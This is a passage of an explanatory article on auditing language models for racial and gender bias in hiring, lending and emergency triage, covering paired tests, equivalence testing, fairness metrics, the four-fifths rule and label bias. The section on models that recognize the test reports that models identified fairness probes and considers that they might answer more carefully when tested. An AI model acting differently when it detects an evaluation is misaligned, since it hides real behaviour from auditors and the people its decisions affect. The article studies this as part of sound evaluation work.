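Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and triage. They took twelve profiles for each field from *AgentFairBench*, put 40 names on each profile and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each request, the model either rated an application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked four applications. The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with White names, and women's names with men's. Repeating these four comparisons for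 each field and response format gave 36 comparisons.

Even if names had no effect, about two of 36 comparisons would look significant at the usual one-in-twenty level. Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this, and none of the 36 remained significant. They also found no sign of the reversal, but their main test of it was too imprecise to rule out one as large as Lukk reported.

A null result can mean that a model is unbiased or that the test was too weak to find the bias. To tell which, an auditor can use a *planted disparity*, adding a bias of known size to the data and checking whether the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, their analysis measured it as 0.48. The analysis also reliably detected a disparity of 0.25, but not 0.10 or 0.05, which are closer to the sizes in dispute.

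An *equivalence test* gives stronger evidence. The auditor chooses a margin, then checks whether the data rule out any larger difference. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of Lukk's effects as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. Losing 0.067 places on average means dropping one place in every 15 rankings. Their first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty of that size, so they added 12,000 more places in rankings, which reduced the largest plausible penalty for Black names to 0.052 places. They decided to add these after seeing the first result, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than if they had planned the test from the start.

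The null result does not rule out small penalties in triage or lending. For triage rankings, the study had a good chance of detecting only penalties of at least 0.232 places, or about one place in every four rankings. In lending, the threshold was 0.132. Some penalties below the triage threshold would matter to a patient waiting for a bed. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names. The difference was not statistically significant after correction, but it is consistent with the small preference found in other audits.

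The number of profiles may help explain why Gao and colleagues found larger gaps in yes-or-no decisions. They used thousands of job advertisements, while Vohra and Ravikiran used twelve résumés. If few of the twelve were borderline, a name would rarely have changed the decision.

An application's position in the list mattered about as much as any group difference. Applications listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ranks vary), while the largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more. Young and Matthews attribute the effect to the switch between rating and ranking, but it came from list position. Shuffling the list removes the problem from an audit, but an employer who always lists applicants in the same order, such as alphabetically, would give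 some of them a lasting advantage.

The same study shows how easily an auditor can create a false result. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. A scheduling error had put the Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

### Labels, names and dialect

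An auditor can signal that a person is Black by stating it, choosing a name or writing in African American English. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, that dialect alone can lead models to racist decisions. The models they tested are now old, but it is still an open question whether different cues give the same verdict.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), including Hofmann, ran a much larger comparison in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled race through names, stated labels, dialect or earlier conversations with the user. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. If two cues for Black users had the same effect on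 a model, both would shift the same answers by similar amounts, and the correlation between the two sets of shifts would be close to 1.

Different lists of Black names shifted the answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and stated labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. With the same type of cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98, so the type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Labels and dialect often produced a difference between the groups, while names and earlier conversations usually produced little. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue.

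These users were asking for advice about their own lives, so the results may not carry over to decisions about applicants. Unlike most cues, dialect also changes the wording of the whole request, so a model may react to unfamiliar phrasing as well as to race. Still, audits based on names, like those by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran, measure only how a model responds to names. An employer whose applicants write cover letters also needs to know how the model responds to the letters.

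### Models that recognize the test

A model that recognizes a fairness test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. To see how often models recognize such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session, showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. Some requests contained four copies of one application under names from four racial groups. When the models chose from a list of answers that included a fairness test, they chose it for all of these requests. When they answered in their own words, they described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

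The multiple-choice figure is inflated, because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of rankings in which the applicants' groups did not differ. When they answered in their own words, they identified as tests only 2% of the rankings that mixed applications of different quality to disguise the test, and none of the requests with a single application. The usual paired test, which shows each version separately, therefore seems much harder to recognize than copies shown side by side. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and an explanation given afterwards doesn't show what influenced the decision.

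It is also unclear whether recognition changed any decisions. The models gave all four copies the same rank every time, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie is the natural answer when applications have the same content, so such a test gives little evidence about real rankings, in which applications differ. Short, artificial prompts have a similar weakness. Work cited by Morla and colleagues found that a model with anti-bias instructions showed bias again when its prompts included realistic details.

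### What the pain audit could and could not exclude

Young and Matthews's audit of pain treatment avoided several of these problems. In Study 1, four *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download, assessed six emergency cases, each presented with eight versions of the patient covering four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated race and sex, and others gave only a name. Study 2 extended the test to 17 models in 24 configurations and added 50 cases written by a clinician.

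In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models copied that number every time. This would have hidden any bias in the pain ratings, so Young and Matthews removed the patient's rating before the main tests.

No difference between patients in Study 1 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither was any of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2 when the correction covered the whole study. A less strict correction, applied separately to each model's results, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. For pain ratings on the clinician-written cases, the data excluded a difference of more than a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons.

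The evidence on opioids is weaker. Study 1 had only six cases, and its confidence intervals extended from 25 percentage points fewer opioid recommendations to 20 points more. The gap between men and women among the real emergency patients in Young and Matthews's review was 11 points, so Study 1 could have missed a bias nearly twice as large. Study 2 narrowed the range, excluding differences of more than 10 points in 229 of 238 comparisons of whether the model offered an opioid. However, 9 of the 17 configurations tested on those cases offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could not have been offered one much more often.

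The choice of names also affected the results. gemma3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names. It rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's and only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit that used only Greg Baker's name for White men would have suggested a small bias against them.

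The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. The share of responses that gave the White male patient the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A hospital that switched models could substantially change its patients' treatment without changing the measured bias.

### Beyond the single decision

A good result in one field is weak evidence of fairness in another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models fairness scores from 0 to 1 on twelve datasets from nine fields. Claude 4 and o4-mini had the two best scores on medical exam questions, 0.81 and 0.76, and the two worst on legal cases, 0.28 and 0.21. The datasets use different measures, so a 0.7 in hiring isn't equivalent to a 0.7 in medicine, but this reversal depends only on how the models rank within each dataset. The paper also weights the scores by the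 severity of possible harm and reports that this changed the ranking considerably, but simple averages of its published scores give nearly the same order.

A paired test also treats every decision as if it were the model's first. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Chicago studied what happens when a model learns from the results of its own decisions. They had models play a hiring game set in an invented city. In each of 40 rounds, the model filled one job from four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

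The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes, such as those resembling doctor or janitor, and measured how evenly each group was spread across them. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of a group's hires in each class, the *entropy* of the group is

> *H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃ + *p*₄ log₂ *p*₄)

Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly across the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The *stratification index* is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups. The index would be 1 if every group's hires were split equally between two of the four classes.

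In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), random hiring gave an index of 0.25, because a few hires per group rarely spread out perfectly. People who had played the same game scored 0.84, and the newest models averaged 1.39. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without written reasoning, more than eight times the score of the older Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of the 15 models tested, at 1.83.

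The models were mostly repeating early successes rather than acting on associations with the invented names, since the groups usually ended up in different jobs from one game to the next. Nearly every hire succeeds, so a model that hires a Tufa doctor who does well has little reason to try a Weki and gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well.

Raising the temperature or asking the models to be fair helped only somewhat. A bonus for hiring from groups that had rarely held that type of job worked much better, bringing almost all models below the index for random hiring. The researchers warn that the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups' success rates really differ, for example because of education. In a similar task about resettling refugees, giving the models each applicant's age and education also reduced stratification.

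Real employers have more information about applicants and usually wait months to learn how a hire turned out. A screener can't form stereotypes in this way if it judges each résumé in a separate request with no record of earlier results. If it remembers past hires, it could form them, and a paired test run before its first decision would be too early to detect them.

Many organizations have a person make the final choice, but that person may follow the model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people who screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI, whose bias the researchers set. According to HR Dive, people who had no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose White and non-White candidates equally often. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the bias, whichever group it favoured. With severely biased advice, their choices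 were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* attributes the 90% figure to recruiters, but the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the participants only as people, so the figure may not apply to professional recruiters. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers argue that rules requiring human involvement do not solve the problem. Their experiment supports this at least for reviewers who see the model's recommendation before they choose, but it doesn't show how reviewers would do if they judged the applicants first.

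### What an audit should report

Bellibatlu and colleagues, Vohra and Ravikiran, and Young and Matthews all recommend ways to make audits more reliable. Together with the problems above, their advice suggests a minimum that every audit should report:

- The model version, date, prompt, answer format and temperature, which should match those in actual use.
- The noise floor for each type of decision, measured on both versions of the cases and shown beside the flip rate.
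- The number of changes in each direction, the gap with its confidence interval, and how many separate cases and comparisons the audit included.
- The smallest gap that the audit could detect or exclude, and whether a smaller one would still matter. If 8.7% of pairs flip, an auditor needs about 1,700 separate cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, and about four times as many for a 1-point gap.
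- The results for each type of cue, with several names per group and at least one cue that appears in the organization's real documents.
- Checks that every group appeared with the same applications and equally often in each list position, and that the analysis could find a planted disparity.
- The final decisions, if people review the model's recommendations.

Model calls can be cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for the responses they analysed from commercial providers. Realistic cases and clinicians' time are harder to obtain. Bellibatlu and colleagues wanted clinicians to define the acceptable actions for each case, but only one clinician had reviewed their four drafts before publication, and two of those drafts were outside her specialty.

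## Comparing groups: selection rates, error rates and calibration

To compare how whole groups fare, which a paired test can't show, an auditor needs a model's decisions about many real people. Most measures also require a record of who was in fact a good worker or had an emergency.

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to flag patients who need a bed urgently. The department sees 1,000 patients from group A, of whom 300 are emergencies, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 150 are. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the emergencies and 10% of the other patients.

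| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Emergencies missed | 60 | 30 |
| Other patients flagged | 70 | 85 |
| Other patients not flagged | 630 | 765 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 31% | 20.5% |
| Share of flagged patients who are emergencies | 77% | 59% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are emergencies | 8.7% | 3.8% |

The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet both groups have grounds for complaint. Patients in group B get urgent beds less often. Among patients the model leaves in the waiting room, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be emergencies as those in group B. And because two in five flags in group B are false alarms, doctors may start to ignore flags for that group.

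### What each measure compares

Let *D* = 1 if a person gets the favourable decision, let *Y* = 1 if the person truly has an emergency (or would be a good worker), and let *S* be the model's score. Under each measure, a different probability must be equal across groups.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Complaint it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(*D* = 1) | "People in my group get fewer urgent beds." |
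| Equalized odds | P(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 1) and P(*D* = 1 given *Y* = 0) | "The model misses more of our emergencies", or "It gives the other group more beds they don't need." |
| Predictive parity | P(*Y* = 1 given *D* = 1) | "A flag is less reliable for my group." |
| Calibration | P(*Y* = 1 given *S* = *s*), for every score *s* | "People in my group are sicker than others with the same score." |

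P(*D* = 1) is the *selection rate*. The two probabilities in equalized odds are the *true positive rate* (TPR) and the *false positive rate* (FPR), and the one in predictive parity is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). The model in the example satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity or predictive parity.

Demographic parity is the only one of the four measures that can be checked without knowing the true outcomes, which makes it practical in hiring, where nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. But a perfect model would flag 30% of group A and 15% of group B, a bigger relative difference than the flawed model produces. Unequal selection rates are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't by themselves show that the model made mistakes.

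A model can have predictive parity without calibration, or the reverse. Predictive parity considers everyone above the threshold together, while calibration considers each score separately. If group A has more severe cases, its flagged patients will tend to score further above the threshold, so a larger share of them will be emergencies even when each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

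### The four-fifths rule

American employment practice turns demographic parity into a number, the *impact ratio*. If *s*<sub>g</sub> is a group's selection rate and *s*<sub>max</sub> that of the most-selected group, then

> impact ratio = *s*<sub>g</sub> / *s*<sub>max</sub>

The *four-fifths rule* treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of *adverse impact*, a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The rule covers hiring, not medicine, but the ratio in the triage example is 20.5/31, or 0.66.

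A low ratio can arise by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also require a statistically significant difference. With *n*<sub>g</sub> and *n*<sub>max</sub> applicants in the two groups and an overall selection rate of *p̂* for both together, they calculate

> *z* = (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *s*<sub>g</sub>) / √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*<sub>g</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>max</sub>)]

and look for a value of at least 1.96. If an employer interviews 6 of 30 Black applicants and 9 of 30 White ones, the ratio is 0.67 but *z* is only 0.89. At the same selection rates, each group would need about 145 applicants before the difference became significant.

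The rule can also miss real discrimination. In Kline and colleagues' field experiment, the names caused a difference in contact rates, but those rates give an impact ratio of 0.92. The older experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan gives 0.67.

The four-fifths rule is least sensitive to bias when a screener accepts nearly everyone. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo had an impact ratio of 0.98, although a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. To fail the rule, the model would have had to reject Black names more than three times as often as White ones.

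Failing the rule can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't make an employer's conduct illegal. In the investigation, the employer may argue that its procedure is job-related and necessary for the business.

The rule's legal status is now uncertain. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses to enforce federal employment law. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion doesn't change the Act, and applicants can still bring claims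 based on unequal effects under it or under state law.

The EEOC plans to withdraw parts of the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review notes that the rule would not bind other agencies that use the Guidelines. The impact ratio will remain a useful statistic whether or not the rule takes effect.

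### Why the measures conflict

The hospital in the example might want flags to be equally reliable in both groups. To see what this would require, let *p* be a group's base rate (30% in group A and 15% in group B). The flagged emergencies then make up *p* × TPR of the group, and the false alarms (1 − *p*) × FPR. Among flagged patients, the ratio of false alarms to emergencies is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

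> (1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR)

which rearranges to

> FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, in a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or never flags an emergency.

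For group B, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 150/850. Matching group A's PPV of 77% makes (1 − PPV)/PPV equal to 70/240. With a TPR of 80%, the false positive rate must be

> 0.176 × 0.292 × 0.8 ≈ 0.041

or about 4%. The model could raise only 35 false alarms in group B instead of 85, while still catching 120 emergencies. A higher threshold for group B would remove false alarms but would also miss more emergencies, so the hospital would need a model that is better at recognizing group B's minor cases. Even then, it would have given up equalized odds, because the false positive rate in group A would still be 10%.

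The hospital could instead make flags in group A less reliable. Flagging 100 more of the group's minor cases would lower its PPV to 59% as well. This is *levelling down*, reaching equality by making one group worse off without helping the other.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is

> FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR)

so if two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR. Such a model flags emergencies no more often than minor cases, and the hospital might as well draw lots.

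A model can have the same selection rate and PPV in both groups, but it may then miss a larger share of the emergencies in one of them. The selection rate multiplied by the PPV is the share of a group who are flagged emergencies, which equals *p* × TPR. This share would therefore have to be the same in both groups. Group A has twice the base rate, so its TPR would have to be half of group B's. If the model caught 80% of the emergencies in group B, it could catch only 40% of those in group A.

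Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in 2016. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, and 70% of the patients with a score of 0.7 are emergencies.
- Emergencies have the same average score in both groups.
- Other patients have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The reason is short. Let *x* be the average score of emergencies and *y* that of other patients. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of emergencies, so *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y* = *p*, and therefore

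> *y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

If *x* is the same in both groups but *p* differs, *y* must also differ unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). In the example, if emergencies averaged a score of 0.8 in both groups, the other patients would average 0.086 in group A and 0.035 in group B.

That difference shrinks as the model improves. If the average for emergencies were 0.95, the difference would fall from 5 points in 100 to about 1.3. A more accurate model therefore reduces the trade-off between measures, though in practice it rarely eliminates the trade-off.

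These results don't make every gap unavoidable. If a model caught 80% of the emergencies in group A and only 60% in group B, for example, no theorem would make that gap necessary. The results also assume that the base rates are correct. If a hospital has overlooked emergencies in group B for years, its records will make group B look healthier than it is.

### A model that passed on parity and calibration

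*EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews's audit from May 2026, applied several of these measures and a paired test to the same models. Its 9,368 cases came from a Boston hospital's emergency department records from 2011 to 2019. Each case included the patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, pain level and medications. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of the patient's gender and race. They then copied each case, except the 22 sex-specific ones, with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group.

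Five models assigned each case a level on the Emergency Severity Index, the main American triage scale, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Young and Matthews set the temperature to 0 and fixed the limits for acceptable results in advance. For parity, they compared the shares of women and men placed in levels 1 and 2:

> parity difference = |P(level ≤ 2 given female) − P(level ≤ 2 given male)|

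with anything under 0.05 acceptable. For calibration, they checked how many women and men at each level the hospital went on to admit (counting transfers and deaths as admissions), and took the largest difference:

> calibration gap = largest |P(admitted given level *k*, female) − P(admitted given level *k*, male)|

with a limit of 0.03. The table shows the results with an ordinary prompt. A directional ratio above 1 means a lean against women.

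| Model | Same level as the nurse | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Parity difference | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 44.3% | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 35.2% | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36.4% | 12.0% | 2.15 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 35.0% | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 37.4% | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

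All five models passed the parity and calibration tests, but DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). The models also rank in opposite orders on the two group measures. Mistral-Small-3.2 has the smallest parity difference and the largest calibration gap, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest parity difference and ties for the smallest calibration gap. A hospital that chose a model by its calibration gap could therefore have picked DeepSeek-V3.1, the model most biased against women.

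DeepSeek-V3.1 could pass the calibration check because the effect is small. A flip rate of 12.0% and a ratio of 2.15 mean that the model rated the woman's case less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man's in 3.8%, a gap of 4.4 points. Suppose 1,000 women belong in level 3, where the hospital admitted 43%, and the model wrongly adds 44 women from level 2, where it admitted 58%. The admission rate for women in level 3 rises only to 43.6%. That rise of 0.6 points is well below the calibration limit of 3 points, so the check would be unlikely to detect a bias of this size.

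The parity difference also loses information because it counts levels 1 and 2 together, so it doesn't change when the model moves a woman from level 1 (resuscitation) to level 2. This matters because all five models assigned level 1 far too rarely. Gemini-3-Flash assigned it in 1.6% of cases, while the nurses had assigned it in 16.8%.

An average over all complaints also doesn't show where the gap between women and men is largest. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The corresponding ratio for Gemini-3-Flash was 4.83 to 1. Differences in heart-attack risk might justify some of these gaps, but the audit did not include clinical judgements of which version of each pair was right.

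Young and Matthews describe the contrast between DeepSeek-V3.1's calibration and its paired results as similar in kind to Chouldechova's, but note that the theorem concerns groups, not pairs. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. However, a model can be calibrated and also treat both versions of a patient alike, so a developer could try to fix DeepSeek-V3.1's lean without giving up calibration.

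Some of these numbers may partly reflect random variation. Young and Matthews measured it by running 500 cases twice on Gemini-3-Flash, and only 2 of 499 usable pairs differed. They didn't repeat this for the other four models, and they ran it through a different service from the main test. Another condition removed name, age and gender, which should have made the two copies of each case identical, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave them different levels 11.9% of the time. Its flip rate of 12.0% may therefore be mostly noise. Noise doesn't explain the direction of the flips, though, because the changes in that condition went both ways equally often.

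Young and Matthews also don't say whether the parity and calibration figures include the swapped copies. If they do, each patient counts once as a woman and once as a man, with the same admission record both times, which would partly explain small gaps. They define a measure for equalized odds but report no values for it. The cases come from a single hospital, leave out what a nurse sees when a patient walks in, and contain nearly three times the usual share of level-1 patients, so the parity figures may not match those in an ordinary emergency department.

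### Bias that disappears in the total

Every group measure also depends on which decisions an auditor pools. The clearest evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues' study of the vendor pymetrics, which covers about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics' algorithms scored applicants on up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The results therefore don't show how a language model would treat résumés, but pooling poses the same problem for any screener.

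Taken together, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule. Its own researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

The rule, however, is meant to be applied to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883 positions. Both figures are corrected for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions.

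The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI gives 26% as the share of applicants, but that is the share of applications.) If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications (29%) would have gone forward. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the highest of several groups' rates is usually high partly by luck.

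Equal selection rates overall can hide unequal rates in individual jobs. In an invented example, a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each of two jobs, one in a warehouse and one in finance. It recommends 80 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 70 White applicants for the finance job. Each group gets 120 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of their overall selection rates is 1. But in finance, the rate for Black applicants is only 0.57 times the rate for White applicants, and in the warehouse, the rate for White applicants is only 0.63 times the rate for Black applicants.

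Pooling positions can also create a gap that no single position has. Suppose the vendor recommends 60% of all warehouse applicants and 20% of all finance applicants, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 Black applicants choose finance, 80 of 100 White applicants choose the warehouse, and the rest choose the other position, the vendor recommends 28% of Black applicants and 52% of White applicants overall. An auditor who saw only these totals would find a ratio of 0.54 and might blame the screener for a difference in where people applied.

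Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by type of occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants. They recommend that auditors test each position separately. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits, but its official guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers. A vendor like pymetrics could therefore pass despite adverse impact in dozens of positions.

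About 60% of applicants in the study gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues think this leads them to underestimate the number of people affected, since many positions had too few identified applicants to test. It may also distort the ratios, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. The researchers had no data on how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not calculate error rates, predictive parity or calibration. The vendor tried to remove bias from each algorithm before use, and an outside study it funded found constraints for this purpose in the seven algorithms examined. Some positions still showed adverse impact, which suggests that a constraint applied in training may not hold for the people who later apply.

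In the same data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Comparing groups would not detect this harm. Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often applicants would be rejected everywhere if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications. In Kline and colleagues' data, by contrast, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as would be expected if decisions were independent.

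One likely cause is that the vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so similar algorithms kept scoring the same performance. Some of these applicants may have suited none of the jobs, which the researchers couldn't check. But when the researchers had 495 of the vendor's algorithms score a random sample of 939 applicants, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 algorithms. Employers that screen résumés with the same language model could produce the same pattern, even if each passed every test of group fairness.

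### Small groups and combinations of traits

A model can select women and men at equal rates, and Black and White people at equal rates, while still disadvantaging Black women. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and interviews 30 Black women, 50 Black men, 50 White women and 30 White men. The selection rate is 40% for Black applicants, White applicants, women and men. But the rate for Black women is only 60% of the rate for White women. Researchers call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026, *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*).

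In *EQUITRIAGE*, GPT-4.1-Nano leaned against younger men and older women, and the two biases largely cancelled out in the overall figure. Its directional ratio was close to even overall, at 1.11, but was 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 1.68 for those aged 65 and over. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio rose from 0.91 in the youngest group to 2.13 in the oldest. Young and Matthews point out that this is the reverse of a well-known pattern in human care, in which the gap in deaths after a heart attack is largest between younger women and men. An auditor who looked only for the known human bias would have focused on younger patients and missed the larger bias against older women.

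Testing every combination of groups quickly leaves too few people in each. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations. An employer with 1,000 applicants would have about 33 in each on average, far fewer than the 145 per group needed to confirm a ratio of 0.67 in the earlier example. Correcting for 30 comparisons also makes real gaps harder to confirm.

Even groups defined by a single trait can be too small to compare. The average position that Bommasani and colleagues studied would have drawn only about 86 applications from people who identified themselves as Black, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too few to test at all. Finding no adverse impact in a position with so few Black applicants is not evidence that the position is fair.

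Small samples can also make differences between groups look more certain than they are. Young and Matthews report that DeepSeek-V3.1's lean against women was strongest among Hispanic patients, with a ratio of 2.79, and weakest among Black patients, at 1.92, but they give no confidence intervals. If Hispanic patients make up the same share of the test cases as of the hospital's records, 7.8%, the ratio of 2.79 is based on about 106 flips, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.8 to 4.3. That range includes the ratio for every other racial group, so the differences by race may be due to chance. The age bands average about 3,000 pairs each, and the trend with age in Gemini-3-Flash is much too large to dismiss as chance.

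Cautious models also leave little data for comparing groups. Boufaied and colleagues gave six models multiple-choice questions about people who differed in race and gender, or in race and social class. When a question didn't contain enough information to identify the right person, the models usually chose "unknown", which was correct. This left few answers in which a model had picked anyone. These were test questions, not decisions about applicants or patients, but an auditor would have the same difficulty with a screening model that refers most borderline cases to a human reviewer.

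An auditor can combine results for the same position over several years, if the model and the kinds of applicants stay similar. A paired test like Lee and colleagues' needs fewer people, because each case can be presented with every combination of traits, but it shows only how the stated traits affect the model's decisions. To learn whether the model misses more emergencies among older Hispanic women, a hospital still needs records of enough of them and a reliable way to tell which ones had emergencies.

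## When the recorded answers are themselves biased

Error rates, predictive parity and calibration all compare a model's decisions with the right answers, but employers, hospitals and universities rarely have those. They have records of what someone decided, such as the urgency level a nurse assigned, the applicants a manager hired or the score an admissions officer gave. Developers train and test models on these recorded answers, which they call *labels*.

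A label often stands for something that nobody can observe directly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as supervisors' reviews standing for job performance, loan defaults for creditworthiness and the cost of care for medical need. *Label bias* is a systematic gap between the label and the quality it stands for. Sometimes people don't agree on what that quality is. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article about selecting medical students, describes the lack of consensus on what makes a good doctor and notes that researchers have often used supervisors' ratings instead.

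Suppose two groups of patients each include 100 emergencies. Nurses mark all 100 in group A as urgent but only 80 in group B, and make no other mistakes. A model that copies the nurses exactly will satisfy equalized odds when an auditor tests it against the nurses' records, with a true positive rate of 100% and no false positives in either group, but it will miss 20 emergencies in group B. A better model that flags all 200 emergencies will appear to raise 20 false alarms in group B.

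*EQUITRIAGE* has this problem, because a model that corrected a nurse's mistake would agree with the nurses less often. The audit's calibration check uses hospital admissions, which are also human decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some records do contain real outcomes, but only for the people a decision-maker selected. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research with the same problem in hiring, credit and medical diagnosis. If a doctor sends a patient home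 without testing for a heart attack, the hospital's records may never show that the patient had one.

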